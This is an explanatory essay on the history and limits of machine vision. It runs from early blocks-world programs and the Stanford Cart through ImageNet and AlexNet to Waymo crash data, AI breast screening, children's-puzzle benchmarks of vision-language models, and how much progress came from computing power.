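Lawrence Roberts avoided this search by assuming that every object had flat faces. Roberts (1963), in *Machine perception of three-dimensional solids*, his doctoral thesis at MIT, set out a system that Mackworth (1976), in *Model-Driven Interpretation in Intelligent Vision Systems*, credits with starting the study of whole scenes. It had three stored models, a cube, a wedge and a six-sided prism, and worked as follows:

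1. One program turns the photograph into a line drawing.
2. A second program looks in the drawing for shapes with three, four or six sides, which could be faces of the models.
3. It compares the way lines and corners connect around such a shape with a few typical views of each model. Stretching a block doesn't alter these connections, and neither do most small changes of viewpoint, so a few views are enough.
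4. It pairs at least four corners in the drawing with corners of the model, and calculates what stretching, turning and moving would bring them together. If the fit is poor, it tries another model.
5. It deletes the lines it has accounted for and starts again on the rest.

The fourth step is the clever one, because it calculates the block's position instead of trying every possibility. At least for blocks, this greatly reduced the hardware needed, and Roberts could use MIT's TX-2, a computer well below 1 MIPS.

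Others extended the approach over the next decade. Adolfo Guzmán's program SEE grouped the regions of a line drawing into separate objects, but he had to keep adding rules as people found drawings on which the old ones failed. In 1971 David Huffman and Maxwell Clowes independently worked out why some drawings make sense and others don't. A line can show an edge that points towards the viewer, an edge that points away, or the boundary of a surface that hides what is behind it, and that surface can lie on either side of the line. With these four possibilities per line, a fork of three lines has 64 readings, but only five can occur where three flat faces meet. A program with a table of these readings could interpret drawings of blocks it had no model for, and reject some drawings of impossible objects.

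Mackworth describes the hope that researchers could master blocks first and then move on to "the fuzzy world of teddy bears". But the geometry that made blocks tractable was of little use for teddy bears, because a teddy bear has no straight edges and a photo of one doesn't reduce to a clean line drawing.

In *The Summer Vision Project*, dated 7 July, Papert (1966) proposed using the MIT laboratory's summer workers to build "a significant part of a visual system", and divided the job among eleven people. By the end of July, their program was to analyse scenes of balls, bricks and cylinders that didn't overlap, with plain faces and a plain background. In August they were to add objects with complicated surfaces, such as a cigarette packet, and then "tools, cups, etc." This plan was more modest than the one in a popular story, in which MIT's professors asked an undergraduate to solve computer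 vision over one summer.

The story exaggerates, but Papert did put cups on the list for August. His method was to find connected regions of constant colour or texture, trace their outlines, and match the outlines against descriptions. The side of a cylinder, for example, has two parallel straight edges joined by two curves. But a shiny cup under a lamp has no region of constant brightness, because one side has a highlight and the other has shading. Papert listed highlight detection and shading among the "elementary examples" of what the program should measure, but both occupied researchers for decades.

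### A metre every ten minutes

*The Stanford Cart and The CMU Rover* (Moravec, 1983) describes how the Stanford Cart, a television camera on wheels with a radio link to a PDP-10, found its way through ordinary rooms. At each stop, the camera slid along a track about half a metre long and took nine pictures. A program picked out about 30 small patches that were easy to find again, such as corners, and searched for each in the other eight pictures. Near objects shift more than distant ones when a camera moves sideways, so every pair of pictures gave an estimate of distance. Estimates from correct matches agreed, while those from false matches were scattered, so two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough. The program then planned a route around everything it had found and drove the Cart forward about a metre.

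The Cart took 10 to 15 minutes to move each metre and about five hours to finish a 20-metre course. A 1-MIPS computer executes 600 million instructions in ten minutes. A 1,000-MIPS computer could do the same work in 0.6 seconds, which would let the Cart move at walking pace with the same methods.

A faster computer alone would not have stopped the Stanford Cart's mistakes. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Stanford Cart in 1979*, it blundered every few tens of metres, and Moravec (1980) describes an outdoor run in which it avoided two obstacles and hit a third. But each run took five hours, so Moravec could study only one or two mistakes a day.

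Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls his supervisor, McCarthy, joking that AI needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. The Cart offers some support for both men. It needed more speed to be useful, but a faster Cart still could not have recognised a cup or told a chair from a box, because it represented every object as a cloud of points to steer around.

### Learning to follow a road

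By the late 1980s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon were using two kinds of program to steer Navlab, a van with computers on board. One group wrote image-processing rules by hand, while Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, trained a neural network. Its input was a camera image of only 30 by 32 pixels and distances from a laser scanner. A middle layer of 29 neurons connected this input to 45 possible steering directions.

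Pomerleau needed images of many kinds of road in many kinds of light. These would have been difficult to collect, so he wrote a program to draw 1,200 artificial roads. Because the program placed each road, it could also supply the correct steering direction for each image. After half an hour of training, the network could drive the van at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through woods on the campus, in sunny autumn weather. His colleagues had taken many months to get similar accuracy from hand-written rules, although their program drove twice as fast on a more powerful computer.

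Pomerleau thought the main advantage was in design, because "the data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features". When he trained the network on roads of one width, its middle neurons learned to respond to whole roads in particular positions, but when the widths varied, they learned to respond to one edge of the road.

*Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that learned in under five minutes by watching a person drive. By the mid-1990s Navlab vehicles were making the long trips that Moravec used as his example of what 100 MIPS could do. But following a road is a narrow task. At a fork, Pomerleau's early network could swing back and forth between the two branches. Human driving also labels its own images, since each moment pairs an image with the correct steering, but people don't label cups, chairs and dogs in the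 course of everyday life.

### Finding faces on a 200-MIPS handheld

Through the 1990s and 2000s, most vision researchers still chose which features, or measurements of parts of an image, their programs would use (Hwang, 2018, *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*). A well-known example, David Lowe's SIFT from 1999, describes a small patch by the directions in which its brightness changes and adjusts for the patch's size and rotation, so the description stays much the same when the object turns or the light changes. A learning program then worked out which combinations of features went with which objects.

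The most successful detector of the period used features like these with much less computation. In *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, Viola and Jones (2001) looked for faces by moving a window across the image at many sizes. Their features were differences in brightness between neighbouring rectangles. A window of 24 by 24 pixels allows more than 180,000 of these, and a learning procedure chose the useful ones. It took the feature that best separated faces from other images, gave more weight to the examples which that feature misclassified, and repeated the process. The first feature chosen compares the eyes with the upper cheeks, which are usually lighter, and the second compares the eyes with the bridge of the nose.

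Adding up the brightness of every dot in every rectangle would be slow. Viola and Jones first built a table in which each entry is the total brightness of all the dots above and to the left of it. The program can then get the total for any rectangle from the entries at its four corners, so a rectangle that covers half the face takes no longer than a tiny one. It takes the bottom-right entry, subtracts the top-right and bottom-left ones, and adds back the top-left one, which it has subtracted twice.

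A detector with 200 features found 95 per cent of faces and raised one false alarm per 14,084 windows. At that rate, it would produce over 5,300 false alarms on a difficult test set of 75 million windows, about ten for each of the 507 real faces. The final detector therefore used more than 6,000 features, in a series of 38 tests. The first test has only two features and takes about 60 instructions. It keeps almost every face and rejects about 60 per cent of the other windows. Each later test examines only the windows that passed the earlier ones, so an average window needed about 10 features instead of 6,000.

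Viola and Jones's detector processed 15 images per second on a 700 MHz Pentium III and two per second on a handheld computer with a 200-MIPS processor. They estimated that it was about 15 times faster than an earlier neural-network detector. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have taken almost eight years to give the same gain.

Faces suit this method because they all have the same layout when seen from the front. A cup may have a handle on either side or none, and chairs vary even more. Each kind of object also needs its own detector and labelled examples.

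### What a convolutional network computes

Like Pomerleau's network, a convolutional network learns its own features, but its design takes into account that an object can appear anywhere in an image. Its basic part is a filter, a small grid of weights. The program places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it, and records the sum of the results. It then moves the filter one pixel at a time, repeating the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

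A simple filter has three rows, each with the weights −1, 0 and 1. On a patch where every row has brightness values of 10, 10 and 80, each row gives −10 + 0 + 80 = 70, for a total of 210. On an evenly lit patch, the total is 0. The filter therefore marks places where dark changes to light from left to right. Adding 20 to every brightness value changes neither total, so the filter also works under this simple change of light.

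A layer has many filters, and each produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The network then shrinks the maps, for instance by keeping only the largest number in each small block, so that moving the object slightly makes little difference. Filters in the next layer work on these maps and can respond to combinations such as two edges that form a corner. After several layers, the last ones turn the maps into a score for each category, and training sets the weights in every layer.

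Sharing one filter across the image reduces the number of weights. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, connecting every pixel to every neuron in a layer of the same size would take about 2.5 billion weights, while a shared five-by-five filter takes 25.

In Japan in 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with this arrangement of layers. LeCun's digit reader of 1989 also used shared filters and trained them in the modern way, and banks used a successor to read cheques in the 1990s. In Karpathy's rerun, later training methods improved even the 1989 design a good deal. For over twenty years, though, most vision researchers considered such networks unsuitable for ordinary photographs.

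### ImageNet and the contest of 2012

Until the late 2000s, researchers had few labelled photographs to train their programs on. Caltech-101, a standard collection from the early 2000s, has about 9,000 images in 101 categories. Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues began to build a much larger one in 2007. They searched the web for pictures of each category and paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check whether each picture matched its category. The result, ImageNet, has 14 million images in about 20,000 categories, by Hwang's count.

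An annual contest started in 2010, using 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. Many photos contain several objects, so each entry could make five guesses per image, and the organisers counted an error only if none of the five matched the label.

| Year | Best entry | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet, a convolutional network | 15.3% |
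| 2012 | Runner-up, with hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2013 | Convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.6% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.3% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet in the 2012 ImageNet contest. It had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's digit reader, in five layers of filters and three ordinary layers. They trained it on two Nvidia GTX 580s, video-game graphics cards that cost about $500 each. The network was too big for one card's memory, so Krizhevsky put half of the filters on each card and let the cards exchange results only at certain layers. Training took five to six days and about 90 passes through the images. The winning entry averaged the predictions of several such networks, some of which had also been trained on other ImageNet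 pictures. Without those pictures the error was 16.4 per cent.

The team also used some newer methods. Older networks passed each neuron's total through an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, where changing a weight has almost no effect and learning stalls. AlexNet's neurons replaced negative totals with zero, which made training about six times faster in a small test network. The team also used dropout to stop the network from memorising its training images, and enlarged the training set by cropping images at random and flipping them left to right.

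People often say that machines passed human accuracy on ImageNet in 2015, based on a human error rate of 5.1 per cent that comes from one person, Karpathy. For a review of the contest by Russakovsky and colleagues (2015), he practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, choosing from the 1,000 categories with example pictures in front of him. GoogLeNet got 6.8 per cent of the same images wrong. A second volunteer, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, got 12 per cent wrong.

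Around 120 of the 1,000 categories are breeds of dog, and in over a third of his errors Karpathy confused similar categories like these. His score therefore partly measures how well he had learned to tell similar breeds apart. It is a reasonable estimate of what a careful person can do on this test after practice, but a poor measure of how well people see.

### What was missing in 2000?

Between 1989 and 2012, researchers gained more computing power, more labelled images and better training methods, and people disagree about which of these explains AlexNet. One way to compare them is to ask what a researcher in 2000 would have lacked.

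AlexNet takes about 1.4 billion floating-point operations to classify one image and about three times as many to learn from it. Training it on 1.2 million images, with 90 passes through the set, took about 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. A good desktop computer in 2000 could do perhaps a billion operations a second in practice, so it would have needed about 14 years. ASCI White, the fastest supercomputer at the end of that year, reached 4.9 trillion operations a second on a standard test. At that speed it could have trained AlexNet in about a day, but it cost around $110 million and the US government had bought it for nuclear weapons research.

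Hwang concludes that a lack of computing power would have held neural networks back even if the data had existed earlier. That seems right for a university group, especially since designing a network takes many training runs. But the computing power did exist in 2000, at a price nobody would have paid to sort photographs. By 2012, two students could get it for about $1,000. More transistors explain only part of this change. Hwang gives 37 million per chip in 2000 and 2.3 billion in 2009, a 60-fold rise. Each of the team's graphics cards did about 500 times as much useful arithmetic per second as the desktop of 2000.

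The labelled images did not exist anywhere in 2000. Few people owned digital cameras, Google had no image search until 2001, and Mechanical Turk did not open until 2005. A determined sponsor could probably have created them. If three people had each spent ten seconds on every picture, and two out of three pictures had proved useless, labelling 1.2 million good ones would have taken 30,000 hours. At $10 an hour, that is $300,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of ASCI White. Finding the pictures would have been harder. Cheap chips helped with this too, by making digital cameras and the web affordable.

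The new methods were missing as well, or at least nobody had put them together. Each needs only a few lines of code, so a researcher in 2000 could have used them if someone had suggested them. They also seem to have mattered less than the other two. Mishkin and colleagues later trained a smaller version of AlexNet with different kinds of neuron, and going back to an S-shaped curve cut the share of correct first guesses from about 47 to about 40 per cent. That loss is serious, but it would not have made the network useless. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland set a record for recognising handwritten digits with ordinary networks and the training rule of the 1980s, using a graphics card and a very large number of slightly distorted training images.

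None of the three was enough alone. The 2012 runner-up had the same 1.2 million images as AlexNet but did no better than the 2011 winner. More computing and the new methods weren't enough without many images either, even together, as Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus showed in 2013. They trained a network much like AlexNet from scratch on Caltech-101, with 30 images per category, and it got 46.5 per cent right, while the best systems with hand-designed features got about 84 per cent. When they trained the same network on ImageNet first and then retrained only its last layer on Caltech-101, it got 86.5 per cent.

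Large labelled collections and cheap computing were therefore both necessary, and each was of limited use without the other. It is less clear whether the methods were necessary. AlexNet might still have won in 2012 without them, by a smaller margin, but nobody had much reason to look for them until networks were large enough to need them.

After 2012, errors in the contest fell from 15.3 to 2.3 per cent. More labelled data can't explain most of that fall, because the contest kept the same 1.2 million training images. Networks became deeper, which at first caused problems. He and colleagues (2015) at Microsoft found that on small images a plain network with 56 layers made more errors than one with 20, even on its training images. They solved this by adding connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged, so that each layer learns only a correction to that input. This let them train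 the 152-layer ResNet, which does about 16 times as much arithmetic per image as AlexNet.

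## Where is machine vision reliable, and where does it still fail?

The last ImageNet winner had an error rate of 2.3 per cent. That is good enough for sorting holiday pictures but not for driving, because a car passes thousands of objects an hour and can kill someone by missing one. Driverless cars nevertheless carry paying passengers in several American cities, and their crash record is some of the best evidence that machine perception works outside the laboratory.

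### Driverless taxis

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs the largest such service in the United States. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues compared its crash rates over 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at a junction | 96% lower |
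| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 92% lower |
| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 82% lower |
| Injury in a crash with a motorcyclist | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death, all types | 85% lower |

The last figure is uncertain because such crashes are rare, and the true reduction could be anywhere from 39 to 99 per cent. All the researchers worked for Waymo, but American regulators require companies to report these crashes, so outsiders can check the counts. The insurer Swiss Re also worked with Waymo to study liability claims over 25.3 million miles. They found two injury claims, where human drivers would have had about 26 over the same distance.

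Waymo has since reported about 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles, up to September 2025. That is still too little driving to compare deaths, since American traffic causes about one death for every 80 million miles. The cars crash less than average drivers, but those drivers include people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, so we can't conclude from this record that the cars see better than attentive drivers.

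The cars also rely on more than cameras. The Jaguars that drove most of these miles have 29 cameras, 6 radars and 5 lidars, which measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses and work even in the dark. The Stanford Cart had to work out distances from its pictures. The cars carry detailed maps and can request advice from remote staff. Tesla started a taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with cameras and no lidar, but at first it put an employee in every car, so its early record isn't comparable.

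Some of Waymo's failures had little to do with seeing. In May 2024 an empty car in Phoenix drove into a telephone pole at low speed. According to the recall notice, the software had given the pole a low "damage score", so it had apparently detected the pole but underestimated the damage a collision would cause. A year later Waymo updated the software of about 1,200 cars after a series of minor collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers, which are thin and easy to overlook.

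### Breast screening

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every breast-screening X-ray. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to one in which software first rated the risk of cancer from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the X-rays rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10, with the software's marks to guide them.

Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women were detected in the software group, compared with 5.0 in the other group. False alarms were almost equally common, at 1.5 and 1.4 per cent, and radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings with the software. Finding more cancers is only useful if they are dangerous, so the researchers also counted cancers found between screenings. In 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without, which suggests that the lighter workload did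 not lead to more missed cancers. A radiologist still looked at every X-ray, so the results support using the software to assist radiologists, not to replace them.

The taxis and the screening software both use networks trained for one job on a great many examples. General vision-language models do much worse on medical images. In *Radiology's Last Exam*, a 2025 test of 50 difficult cases, specialists got 83 per cent right, trainees 45 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5 30 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 51 per cent later that year.

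### How a vision-language model takes in an image

A language model works on tokens, each of which it represents as a long list of numbers. To add vision, developers convert an image into lists of the same kind:

1. A program resizes the image and cuts it into square patches, typically 14 or 16 pixels wide.
2. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns each patch into a list of numbers. It also compares the patches with one another, so the list for a cup's handle can reflect the cup beside it.
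3. A small connecting network converts these lists to the format of the language model's tokens, often merging neighbouring patches to save work.
4. The language model receives the image tokens together with the words of the question and predicts an answer one token at a time.

Detail can disappear at each step. An early open model, LLaVA-1.5, shrank every image to 336 by 336 pixels and cut it into 576 patches. In a phone photo 4,000 pixels wide, a cup handle 20 pixels across would shrink to less than two. Newer models accept larger images, but this takes a lot of computation, so faster hardware helps directly. Doubling an image's width and height produces four times as many tokens. The language model compares tokens with each other, so the number of comparisons rises sixteenfold.

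The encoder's training causes a different kind of loss. Many encoders learned by matching web images with their captions, which rarely mention details such as which way a dog is facing or exactly where two lines cross. In 2024, Tong and colleagues found pairs of images that a widely used encoder treats as nearly identical but people can easily tell apart. On questions about these pairs, people scored 95.7 per cent and GPT-4V, OpenAI's best vision model at the time, scored 38.7 per cent.

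Even when the encoder keeps a detail, the language model may not use it. Stephanie Fu and colleagues (2025) tested several open vision-language models on simple visual questions. Reading the answers directly from the encoders' output worked far better than asking the complete models, which often did little better than chance.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly acquire "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He explained this contrast, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and have evolved large, efficient parts of the brain for it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people are not very good at it. Seeing feels effortless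 because the work is unconscious, so programmers can easily underestimate how much computing it needs.

The order of events only partly fits Moravec's claim that the older a skill is in evolution, the harder it is for machines. Computers beat the world chess champion fifteen years before AlexNet, as he would expect. But language is also recent in evolution, and networks could recognise photographed objects well several years before they could write a coherent page. People also remember the tasks that are easy for a child and hard for a machine, or the reverse, and pay little attention to the many that are easy or hard for both. Nobody has drawn a fair sample of tasks and checked whether difficulty for machines rises with evolutionary age.

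Several groups have tested the paradox's more limited claim, that machines lack visual skills that small children have, and the results depend a good deal on the skill tested. For ObjectNet, a 2019 image collection, researchers paid people to photograph household objects at home from odd angles and in unusual places or positions, such as a chair lying on its side. Networks that did well on ImageNet scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet. By 2022 Google's CoCa, trained on several billion images, named 82.7 per cent of the ObjectNet objects correctly, less than four points below the score it achieved on ImageNet without training on ImageNet. Training on much more data therefore largely solved the problem of recognising objects in odd positions.

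Questions about position and shape were harder. BLINK, a 2024 test, has 3,807 questions on tasks such as judging which of two points is nearer to the camera. People scored 95.7 per cent, GPT-4V scored about 51, and guessing would have scored 38. The same year, *Vision language models are blind* tested four leading models on simple drawings, with questions such as whether two circles overlap or how many times two lines cross. The models averaged 58 per cent, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 78.

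### BabyVision

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Vision*, set out to measure this more systematically. They took their ideas for tasks from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development, then collected about 4,000 similar images from the web. They discarded any image that depended on reading or cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer. The final test has 388 questions of 22 types in four groups:

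- Fine discrimination covers small differences, such as finding the odd one out among similar figures or the shadow that matches an object.
- Visual tracking covers following a line through a tangle, a route through a maze or a path on a metro map.
- Spatial perception covers counting stacked blocks when some are hidden, or working out how folded paper will look.
- Pattern recognition covers rotations, reflections and overlays.

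Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test. The models ran at their highest reasoning setting, and each score is an average of three runs.

| Group | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL 235B (best open model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine discrimination | 92.3% | 53.7% | 27.3% | 23.3% |
| Visual tracking | 94.6% | 43.4% | 34.9% | 16.9% |
| Spatial perception | 94.7% | 46.2% | 35.2% | 20.9% |
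| Pattern recognition | 97.8% | 53.9% | 54.9% | 29.4% |
| All questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 22.2% |

The published table swaps Gemini's averages for discrimination and spatial perception, but Gemini's scores on the individual types fit only the order above. So Gemini was weakest at tracking and spatial perception, while GPT-5.2 was weakest at fine discrimination. Grok 4 scored 16.2 per cent overall and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 14.2.

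The gaps are larger for some types of task. The adults always counted the stacked blocks correctly, while Gemini did so in 20.5 per cent of cases. Adults connected the ends of tangled lines correctly 89.5 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for Gemini and 31.6 per cent for GPT-5.2. In one of these puzzles, winding lines lead from a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. Gemini described the cup's route in confident detail, but it apparently switched to another line at a crossing and ended up at the apple core's bin.

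Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children per age group. Most models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. The children came from a single school and answered only 20 questions, so the exact ages don't mean much, but the adults' lead on the full test is far too large to be due to chance.

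Larger models did better, but not by much. The Qwen3-VL family from the Chinese company Alibaba comes in several sizes with similar training:

| Weights | BabyVision score with step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|
| 4 billion | 14.6% |
| 8 billion | 13.1% |
| 32 billion | 17.4% |
| 235 billion | 22.2% |

Increasing the number of weights nearly 60-fold raised the score by less than eight points, although the largest model uses only about 22 billion of its weights for each token, so its computation grew much less than its size. Training on similar puzzles was a less expensive way to raise the score. Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight model on 1,400 of them, rewarding correct answers, for about three days on eight chips. Its score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 per cent, slightly above the model four times its size. Tracking did not improve, though, and accuracy at connecting lines fell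 from 12.3 to 3.5 per cent. The researchers suggest that this training mostly improves reasoning in words, which is of little use for following a line.

### KidVis and the question of size

A second test, *KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), appeared in the same month. Its 500 multiple-choice questions cover ten tasks that children of six or seven can do, including reading clocks, finding hidden figures, assembling jigsaws and tracing paths. Three children averaged 95.32 out of 100. GPT-5 scored 67.33 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.51, while none of the 16 open models reached 40. Three children are a very rough baseline, but only a large error would close the 28-point gap between them and GPT-5.

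Tracking was again a weak point. GPT-5 scored 48 on it and 82 on tasks that draw on visual memory. Wang and colleagues suspect that the patches cause this weakness. A thin line that crosses many patches reaches the model as separate pieces, and the model has to work out which ones belong together. They also found that models' prior knowledge overrides what the image shows. A model may report that a cat with five legs has the usual four.

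Wang and colleagues describe a "Scaling Law Paradox", because larger models did not see proportionally better:

| Family | Scores from smallest to largest model |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4, 8 and 30 billion weights) | 34.3, 38.6, 36.3 |
| InternVL3.5 (4, 8, 14 and 38 billion) | 31.7, 30.3, 34.1, 33.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT (8, 72 and 110 billion) | 23.8, 30.1, 29.8 |

The evidence for a paradox is weak. The 30-billion Qwen model uses only about 3 billion weights per token, fewer than the 8-billion model, so its lower score is not surprising. Many of the open models also scored close to chance on tracking, and a test can't measure improvement well when it is far too hard for every model tested. The larger and smaller models in these families often have the same vision encoder, so the comparison shows that enlarging the language model alone doesn't improve vision much. It doesn't show what would happen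 if developers scaled up everything. The score of OpenAI's models rose from 40 for GPT-4o in May 2024 to 67 for GPT-5 in August 2025.

### Seeing several cars and naming one

Not every wrong answer about an image comes from poor sight. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Enough*, published in September, asked models questions such as "What color is the car?" about photos with several cars of different colours. A good answer would list the cars or ask which one the user means. The researchers counted how often five models named one colour instead, over 457 such photos:

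| Model | Question alone | Told to list the candidates first | Candidates marked on the photo | Marks plus steps for deciding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 99% | 55% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 96% | 49% | 90% | 9% |
| GLM-4.6V | 99% | 62% | 95% | 12% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 100% | 85% | 100% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 10% | 24% | 11% |

The second column of figures matters most. After listing the cars and their colours, Mistral's model still usually picked one. Marking the cars hardly helped four of the five models, so overlooking cars was not the problem. All five did better when instructed to inspect the marked objects, judge whether the question singled one out, and only then decide. With that instruction, they still answered at least 99 per cent of questions correctly when there was only one candidate.

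The first column is weaker evidence of poor vision than it seems. Someone who asks about "the car" usually means the most prominent one, and a person might well name its colour without counting the others. A model that gives one answer may be following the same conversational habit, which would be much easier to change than a failure to see the other cars.

In another experiment, Dai and colleagues showed models photos of activities such as cutting or assembling something, and asked what stage the activity had reached. The five models averaged 26.7 per cent accuracy on changes to physical objects. Accuracy rose by 53 points when the researchers told the models which distinction mattered in each photo, for instance whether a tool was already touching the object, and how to check it. Part of this gain came from reducing the possible answers to two, which alone raised accuracy by about 29 points.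 The models could not easily supply this guidance themselves, because they identified the relevant distinction in only 37 to 62 per cent of cases.

General advice to check the evidence had mixed effects. On 100 true-or-false statements about where objects were, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 44 to 87 per cent but lowered that of Mistral's model from 73 to 70. Gemini's original score was worse than tossing a coin, so something other than sight must have been wrong with its answers, and such a score doesn't measure how well a model sees.

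### Resolution, words and drawing

These tests may put a model at a disadvantage if it receives a shrunken image, because thin lines can become too blurred to detect. Resolution can't explain every failure, because Wang and colleagues used images of at least 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. Qwen3-VL converts an image of that size into about 4,000 tokens, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels. But some models shrink large images before processing them, so thin lines may still be lost.

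Another objection is that the models have to answer in words. Chen and colleagues blame much of the failure on a "verbalization bottleneck", in which a model turns an image into language before reasoning about it and loses whatever language can't express. This plausibly describes Gemini's long account of the cup's route, but it isn't literally how the models work, since the image tokens are numbers, not words, and remain available while the model writes its answer. The adults also had to answer in words, though they could trace the lines with a finger first.

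Image generators also did badly when they could draw their answers, so words may not be the main obstacle. Chen and colleagues adapted 280 of their questions so that a generator could mark the answer on the picture. Google's Nano Banana Pro got 18.3 per cent right and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 got 9.8 per cent. All three generators they tested failed every maze and every tangle of lines. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because the models are different and a maze counted as solved only if the drawn path followed the reference route.

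### BabyVision scores six months later

By July 2026 the best published BabyVision scores were close to the adults' 94.1 per cent. A table from Kimi (2026), the model brand of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, compares its new K3 with four competitors. All of them could write and run Python programs during the BabyVision test. ZeroBench is a set of 100 difficult visual puzzles whose designers chose questions that every leading model failed in early 2025. PerceptionBench is Moonshot's own unpublished test of basic perception.

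| Model | BabyVision with Python | ZeroBench without Python | ZeroBench with Python | PerceptionBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.5% | 23% | 46% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.9% | 17% | 35% | 59.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7% | 23% | 41% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 22% | 41% | 55.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.2% | 17% | 34% | 47.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro's January score of 49.7 per cent on BabyVision is no longer the state of the art. It is less clear how much better the models now see, because some of the improvement may come from running Python. A program can crop and enlarge part of an image, count separate patches of one colour, or find the way through a maze by testing which pixels connect. Python roughly doubled scores on ZeroBench. If it also doubled Claude Fable 5's score on BabyVision, the model would get about 45 per cent without it, slightly less than Gemini 3 Pro in January.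 That is the pessimistic case, because Python added only 4 to 9 points on questions about scientific charts.

Whether tool use should count as part of a model's visual ability depends on the application. People put a ruler on a map or follow a wire with a finger, and we don't take that as a sign of poor eyesight. Someone who uploads a wiring diagram wants the right answer and won't care whether the model ran a program to find it. But a method that takes a minute to write code is far too slow for a robot reaching for a cup on a cluttered table.

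The test may also have become easier to beat. Chen and colleagues put the questions online in January, so developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident, and could easily make thousands of similar puzzles. Even the small 8-billion-parameter model gained almost five points after training on 1,400 such puzzles. PerceptionBench is a partial check on this, because Moonshot's competitors can't have trained on it. None of the five models, including Moonshot's own, reached 60 per cent on it. But Moonshot designed the test and reports no human score, so people might also find some of the questions hard.

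## How much of the progress came from computing power, and how much of that from Moore's Law?

Speech recognisers, parsers and object recognisers all improved sharply once developers trained large networks on a lot of data, which took far more computing than earlier systems had used. Moore's Law accounts for only part of the improvement, because developers also bought more chips, ran them for longer and found better methods.

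### From AlexNet to GPT-4

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, puts the training compute of AlexNet at 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP and that of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published one. The increase is about 45 million-fold, or 25.4 doublings in ten and a half years, one every five months. Moore's Law, at one doubling every two years, gives 5.2 doublings over the same period, a factor of 37.

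Counting growth in doublings makes sense because its causes multiply together. If chips give four times as much computing per dollar and the budget grows eightfold, computing grows 32-fold, which is five doublings. Two come from chips and three from money, so chips account for 40 per cent of the doublings.

Estimates of price-performance differ with the chips they cover. Epoch AI found that for 470 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, the computing that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years. For the models that researchers used in machine learning, it doubled every 2.07 years. Epoch AI's latest estimate is 1.7 years, but it starts in 2023, after OpenAI had trained GPT-4. Applied to the whole period from AlexNet to GPT-4, these rates give:

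| Measure | Doubling time | Gain in 10.5 years | Share of the increase in training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar, all graphics chips | 2.5 years | 18-fold | 16% |
| Computing per dollar, machine-learning chips | 2.07 years | 33-fold | 20% |
| Moore's Law | 2 years | 37-fold | 21% |
| Computing per dollar, AI chips sold since 2023 | 1.7 years | 65-fold | 24% |

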